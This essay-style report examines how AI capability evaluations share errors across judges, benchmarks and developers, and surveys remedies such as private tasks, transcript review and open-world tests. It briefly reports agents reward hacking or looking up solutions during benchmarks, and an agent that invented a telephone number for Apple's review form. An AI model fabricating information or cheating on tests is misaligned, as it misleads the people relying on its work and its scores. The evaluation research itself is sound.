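Assessors' errors would have a correlation of 0.8 if a shared flaw typically shifted scores by 8 percentage points and each assessor's own mistakes typically shifted them by another 4. A single assessor would typically be off by √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9 points. Averaging five such assessors would reduce this only to about 8.2 points, while averaging five independent assessors with equally large errors would reduce it to 4.

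The idea is much older than AI testing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on their combined precision tends to be "remarkably low".

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated among language models that act as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. In a wider comparison, leading models from different companies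 shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

Kohli got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. On one set of questions about how sentences relate, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining their votes hardly helped.

These judges were marking answers, not deciding whether a model was dangerous, so the correlations between their judgements do not carry over to safety assessments. But the correlations do show that using models from several companies does not guarantee independent judgements, which matters directly for suites such as PaperBench, where a language model does the marking.

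Judges' accuracy matters as well as their independence, because a weak judge can be independent and still add little. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 by adding five weaker judges to six strong ones. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### A small chance of a shared flaw

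The effective number describes how precise an average is. But a safety decision often depends on whether the model passes every test, and then even a small chance that the tests share a flaw can matter a lot.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and each of five tests clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and a safe model 90% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent and all five clear the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 7,400.

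Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them clear every model, but each test on its own is as reliable as before. After five clear results, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 48, roughly 150 times higher than in the independent case. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, so a sixth test with the same flaw would barely reduce it, and finding out whether the flaw exists would help much more.

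In this example, the correlation between the tests' mistakes on dangerous models is only about 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 2.7 independent tests. Tests can therefore look fairly independent on average and still share the most important failure.

### When each developer tests its own model

The formula fits cases in which several organisations assess the same model, as OpenAI and METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers test only their own models. If Google DeepMind finds that Gemini cannot automate research, it has not tested whether Claude can. But developers can share an inference from score to risk, for example that a model below a certain score on RE-Bench cannot do a research team's work. An error in that inference would affect every company that uses it.

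Sharing a benchmark suite can make it less likely that any developer wrongly clears a dangerous model, but more likely that all of them do. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%, and the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on one suite, and its only possible flaw would mislead all five, both chances are 10%.

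So a common suite makes it less likely that any dangerous model gets through, provided it is as reliable as the separate tests it replaces. If releasing even one such model could cause a catastrophe, this is a good argument for common tests. But when the common suite fails, no developer's results would warn the others. With separate tests, if one of the five developers missed the danger, the other four would probably recognise it. The value of their warning depends on whether that developer, or a government, would act on it.

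### Whether a few benchmarks are enough

A more direct reason to worry less about using only a few benchmarks is that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. A few benchmarks may therefore be nearly as informative as many.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's position on that scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The fit is impressive because METR's time horizons come from a separate collection of tasks.

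Other researchers have looked for a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation across 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Both studies took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their results are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component explained only about half the variation in a more varied set of benchmarks that included video and games.

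This evidence supports combining many benchmarks more than it supports relying on one or two. Ho and colleagues found that the typical single benchmark explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, but SWE-bench Verified predicted them worse than guessing the average.

A general factor also separates weak models from strong ones much better than it separates the strongest from each other, and safety decisions are usually about the strongest models. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's scale. By the study's formula, that difference corresponds to roughly a factor of two in time horizon.

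Newer models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the pattern. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Much of the connection between benchmarks remained, even though the adjustment also removed some real progress.

### Whether a general factor would reveal a missing skill

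A general factor can only summarise the abilities that its benchmarks test. If twelve benchmarks all tested programming, their scores would probably rise together whether or not models were also learning to choose good research questions. One component might then explain 95% of the variation in scores, but that would not be evidence about how well models choose questions.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the scores rise together, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

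In the deep world, a few good benchmarks would be a reasonable guide to research ability, including the parts they don't test. In the contingent world, a skill could lag far behind if no developer worked on it. More dangerously, a skill could also advance without changing scores on the common suites if a company trained for it privately.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, which it jokingly named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly Claude models, are better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would predict. This matches what Anthropic appeared to be working on. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that the gap between mathematics and the general index had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.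 The scores alone cannot show whether the gap closed because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because the models improved generally.

Zhu's results were also mixed. The four benchmarks meant to represent paid work did not form their own factor. But several factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark better than one factor did, at least with the simple linear methods that worked best. With another family of methods, the single factor predicted better. The complete data covered only 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different settings.

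Even when a general factor is strong, a model can be better or worse at one skill than the factor predicts. If research judgement were as closely tied to the general factor as the average benchmark in Zhu's data, the factor would explain 79.4% of the variation between models. The typical error in predicting one model's judgement would then be √(1 − 0.794), or about 0.45 standard deviations, and the 95% range would extend almost 0.9 standard deviations either side of the prediction. That is accurate enough to tell a poor model from a leading one, but often not enough to tell whether a leading model is above or below a threshold.

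The errors could be larger for a model built for a single purpose. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to do AI research could therefore get an unremarkable score on a general index.

An AI that can write a complicated program may still fail at simpler things that a person with that skill could usually do. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives this as a reason to extend the index from one scale to four.

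Epoch AI proposes testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. TasteVal comes close to such a test, and its results support both sides. Models' skill at choosing experiments followed the general index, but the relationship changed after December 2025.

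### What older studies found about reused tests

Researchers have long worried that a popular test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If thousands of people choose methods by their scores on the same questions, they may end up with methods that happen to suit those questions but work no better on others. This can happen even if nobody trains on the answers.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models were less accurate on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which uses small pictures, and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but they stayed in almost the same order.

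The newest models lost less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. If overuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest to adapt to the old questions. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

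*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offered one explanation for why the tests had lasted. The researchers compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. A new model that gets nearly the same images right as an old one has few new chances to score well by luck. This similarity protects a test from overuse, but it also makes agreement between models weaker evidence when they act as judges.

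These results are reassuring about rankings, but safety thresholds usually depend on absolute scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not. The best ImageNet model stayed near the top on a second version of the test, even though its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. If a company had set an alert threshold at 80%, whether the model triggered it would have depended on which of the two carefully built versions the company used.

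ImageNet's test set was also large, with 50,000 images. According to Mania and colleagues, chance can distort the scores of *k* models tested on *n* questions by on the order of √(log k ÷ n), even if nobody adapts to the results. For 100 models, that is about one percentage point on ImageNet, 10 points on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 34 points on Cybench's 40 challenges. These figures are rough upper limits, and typical errors are smaller, but small suites clearly have much less protection.

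The training data have also changed. Image models learned from the same set of labelled pictures, while language models learn from different, mostly undisclosed collections of text. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, points out that rankings are stable only when all models have the same training data. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found that language benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same practice on a benchmark's subject before the test.

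Benchmarks that report many separate scores may become unreliable sooner with repeated use. One theory is that older benchmarks stayed reliable because researchers responded mostly to clear improvements over the best total score so far. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) showed that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more models can be the best on at least one.

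Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions, each of which switched at random between two existing models. In 49% of trials, an attacker who saw total scores only when they set a new record could build a system that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The figure was 95% when the attacker saw results for each type of task. Allouah and Duchi made these attacks deliberately, and they leave open how often ordinary development produces the same result.

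### What common tests make possible

Common tests let people compare results. If two models attempt the same tasks, luck in the choice of tasks affects both, so the difference between their scores is more precise than if they had attempted different tasks. A government needs this kind of evidence to judge whether one company's model is far ahead of another's.

The advantage depends on assessors running the test in the same way, which they often don't, as the conflicting scores in *Evaluation Cards* showed. A common scaffold would fix much of this, but it would also give everyone the same elicitation errors. It may still be a good choice for ranking models, but it is a bad one for ruling out a dangerous ability.

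Finding mistakes in a shared test also helps everyone who uses it. Engineers spent 404 hours on the new version of SWE-bench Pro, and all its users can benefit from that work. A company with a private test, such as OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has to arrange such a review itself.

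## Ways to reduce dependence on the same tests

Evaluators have tried several remedies, from hiding the tasks to watching one agent work for days. Each removes only some of the errors that assessors share, and most are expensive.

### Keeping answers out of the training data

The easiest remedy is a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published tasks. Both measures reduce contamination only if developers cooperate, and neither fixes unfair tests. They would have helped SWE-bench very little, because its answers are also in the public code of the projects it draws on, where the benchmark's makers cannot put a canary string.

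Private tasks give stronger protection, but an evaluator has to send them to the model, and the company hosting it could keep a copy. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that can guarantee they will retain no data. Google DeepMind has announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In principle, such an environment could let an outside body test a company's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

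The American government is building private tests that many developers can share. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, launched in July 2026, in which outside experts supply unpublished data and NIST scores every company's model on it in the same way. The service starts with models that interpret images, not with agents. CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with Scale AI on 600 held-out chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones.

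Secret tasks can still be broken, however, and their faults are harder to find. The audits of SWE-bench Pro, for example, could not cover the tasks that Scale had held back. If every developer and government relied on one secret suite, that would solve the problem of leaked answers but not the other problems of depending on the same tests.

### Tasks that experts write and grade

OpenAI recommends its own GDPval, a test of professional office work, as an example of how to write private tasks and grade them fairly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. To grade a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's without being told which is which. Experts can accept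 a good answer in an unexpected form, so this method avoids the over-strict unit tests that spoiled SWE-bench Verified.

Having experts compare answers takes a lot of labour. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for every model. That is about a year of full-time work for one person, though each model takes less time if an expert ranks several models' answers together. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which model had written an answer, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

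OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and offered it to the public as a cheaper but imperfect substitute. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that a language model grades. Assessors who choose that version to save money again rely on the same grader. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks, so later models may have trained on them.

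GDPval has some of the same gaps as the older suites. Each task comes with full instructions, and none involves conversations with colleagues or a company's own software. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. OpenAI does not include GDPval in its published tests of AI self-improvement, but GDPval's method could work for AI research if researchers wrote and graded the tasks. FrontierCode already does something similar for programming, with tasks written by open-source maintainers.

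### Replacing tasks regularly

Adding new tasks reduces contamination and saturation for a while, and developers can fix mistakes in old ones at the same time. When METR (2026) enlarged its time-horizon collection in January, it also revised 53 of the existing tasks, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. Only 102 of the resulting 228 tasks were unchanged.

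An update on that scale makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a different scaffold. A developer who judges a new model safe because it scores below an older one may therefore be unable to run the older model on the new tasks. Keeping some tasks from one edition to the next helps, as does a fixed rule for choosing new tasks, which METR did not have.

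Human time is the larger constraint on building new tests. METR spent several researcher-years collecting human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set of baselines is still incomplete. New tasks can also become too easy before anyone uses them. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which agents rewrite large existing programs, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

Replacing a benchmark also fails if the new one is built the same way as the old one, as SWE-bench Pro was. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it asked for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, instead of more tasks taken from the history of existing projects.

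### Reading transcripts and setting clear rules

CAISI searched its transcripts for cheating and recommends that other evaluators do the same. Its AI reviewers at first flagged far too much, such as any use of the internet, and CAISI then narrowed the criteria. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI showed them each task's intended solution. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, because a single reviewer sometimes raised a false alarm or missed real cheating.

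Transcript review can catch reward hacking and agents looking up solutions, but it does little against contamination and cannot add the tasks that benchmarks lack. If many evaluators use the same few models as reviewers, they may all miss the same kind of cheating.

CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. In CVE-Bench, where an agent attacks a server through a known flaw, the old rules allowed only the files and machines that CAISI provided, so agents were not allowed to download the program's source code, which a human security researcher would normally do. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. They also state that an agent fails if it crashes the server by some means other than the known flaw. Models that ignore an unclear rule can score higher as a result, and an overly strict rule can make a capable model look weak.

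Internet access raises the same difficulty. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because it found in its transcripts that agents often had legitimate reasons to go online. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only from their published transcripts. CAISI wants benchmark makers to specify such settings, so that evaluators who use the same benchmark are at least running the same test.

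METR also reviews its transcripts, which is one reason its results take so long. The about 1,000 runs in a time-horizon measurement could in theory finish in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and several people check the suspicious runs. It cannot cover every release, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon.

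### A few long tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff from the UK's AI Security Institute, propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations. In these evaluations, an agent attempts one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually involving real websites, customers or software. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators then study the agent's actions in detail instead of relying on an overall score.

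Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. If a task is precise enough for a program to grade, developers can also train models on it, so models may master tasks of that type without getting much better at messier work. But an agent may fail a benchmark task because a website blocks automated visitors, or because the evaluators could not afford to give it enough computing time. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents built a compiler, which is too much to spend on each task in a benchmark of several hundred.

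For their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules, the evaluators' own safeguards or a software crash. The other time was the agent's fault, because it lost track of its login details.

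The transcripts showed problems that a passing score would have hidden. When Apple asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store picture had obvious formatting errors.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The evaluators also needed about eight hours to set up the equipment. Tasks that require expert judgement cost much more. In the later shadow evaluations of AI research, which used the same approach, experts took days to review the papers.

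The experiment shows that the task is possible but not that the agent is reliable, because one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. For a dangerous ability, whether the task is possible may be the more urgent question. A failure is much less informative, because the agent might have succeeded with better tools or on a different task. Open-world evaluations are therefore a useful supplement to the shared suites for detecting dangerous abilities, but they are poor at ruling them out.

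Tests in which teams choose their own tasks also reduce the risk of shared errors, because different teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The tests may still share a scaffold, as the app experiment and the main shadow evaluations did with OpenClaw. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot rank models, since luck may matter more than the difference between two agents. Nobody can repeat a test exactly after the websites it used have changed. The researchers published the full transcripts so that others can check their conclusions, and they ask other evaluators to do the same and to record every human intervention.

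### Common tests with private additions

Assessors who used only their own tasks would lose the comparisons that common tests allow, and outsiders would find it harder to judge a developer's reasons for abandoning a test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published its criticism of SWE-bench Pro the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. That timing invites suspicion, but the tasks were public and Datacurve had already found faults in them. Publishing tasks is also becoming more valuable as AI agents make audits cheaper.

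Assessors could keep these advantages by all running the same small public set of tasks under the same conditions, with each adding private tasks. Suppose five assessors test a model on one common suite, and a flaw in the suite typically shifts scores by 8 percentage points. Averaging their results does not reduce this error, because all five share it. If the common tasks count for half of each result and private tasks for the other half, and each assessor's private tasks have an unrelated flaw of the same typical size, the typical error in the average falls to √(4² + 4² ÷ 5), or about 4.4 points.

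If the common and private tasks are of the same kind, a model that does unusually well on the common ones may have seen the answers. METR compared public and private tasks but could not tell whether this had happened with Claude Opus 4.6, because all the RE-Bench tasks in the comparison were public. Each private set also needs different authors, or the sets may all contain the same mistakes.

Parts of this design are already in use. The British institute mixed public and private hacking challenges in 2024, and SWE-bench Pro has public and held-out sets, although one company made both sets. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to protect their tasks could publish transcripts for a representative sample of them and keep the rest secret.

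Better reporting would make any of these arrangements easier to check. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues launched in June 2026, combine information about a benchmark, a model and a test run in one public record. Each card shows whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reported scores differ.

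The first cards showed that 96.5% of the results examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every agent result lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. When a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers disclosed none.

Evaluation Cards can help readers notice when two reports depend on the same test, though they don't correct any scores. To expose a monoculture in safety decisions, a card would also need to record which decision relied on the score. Reuel and colleagues are connecting the system to Hugging Face and discussing it with CAISI and the British institute. They chose not to grade developers on disclosure, so a company that leaves its cards largely empty faces no penalty beyond the visible gaps.
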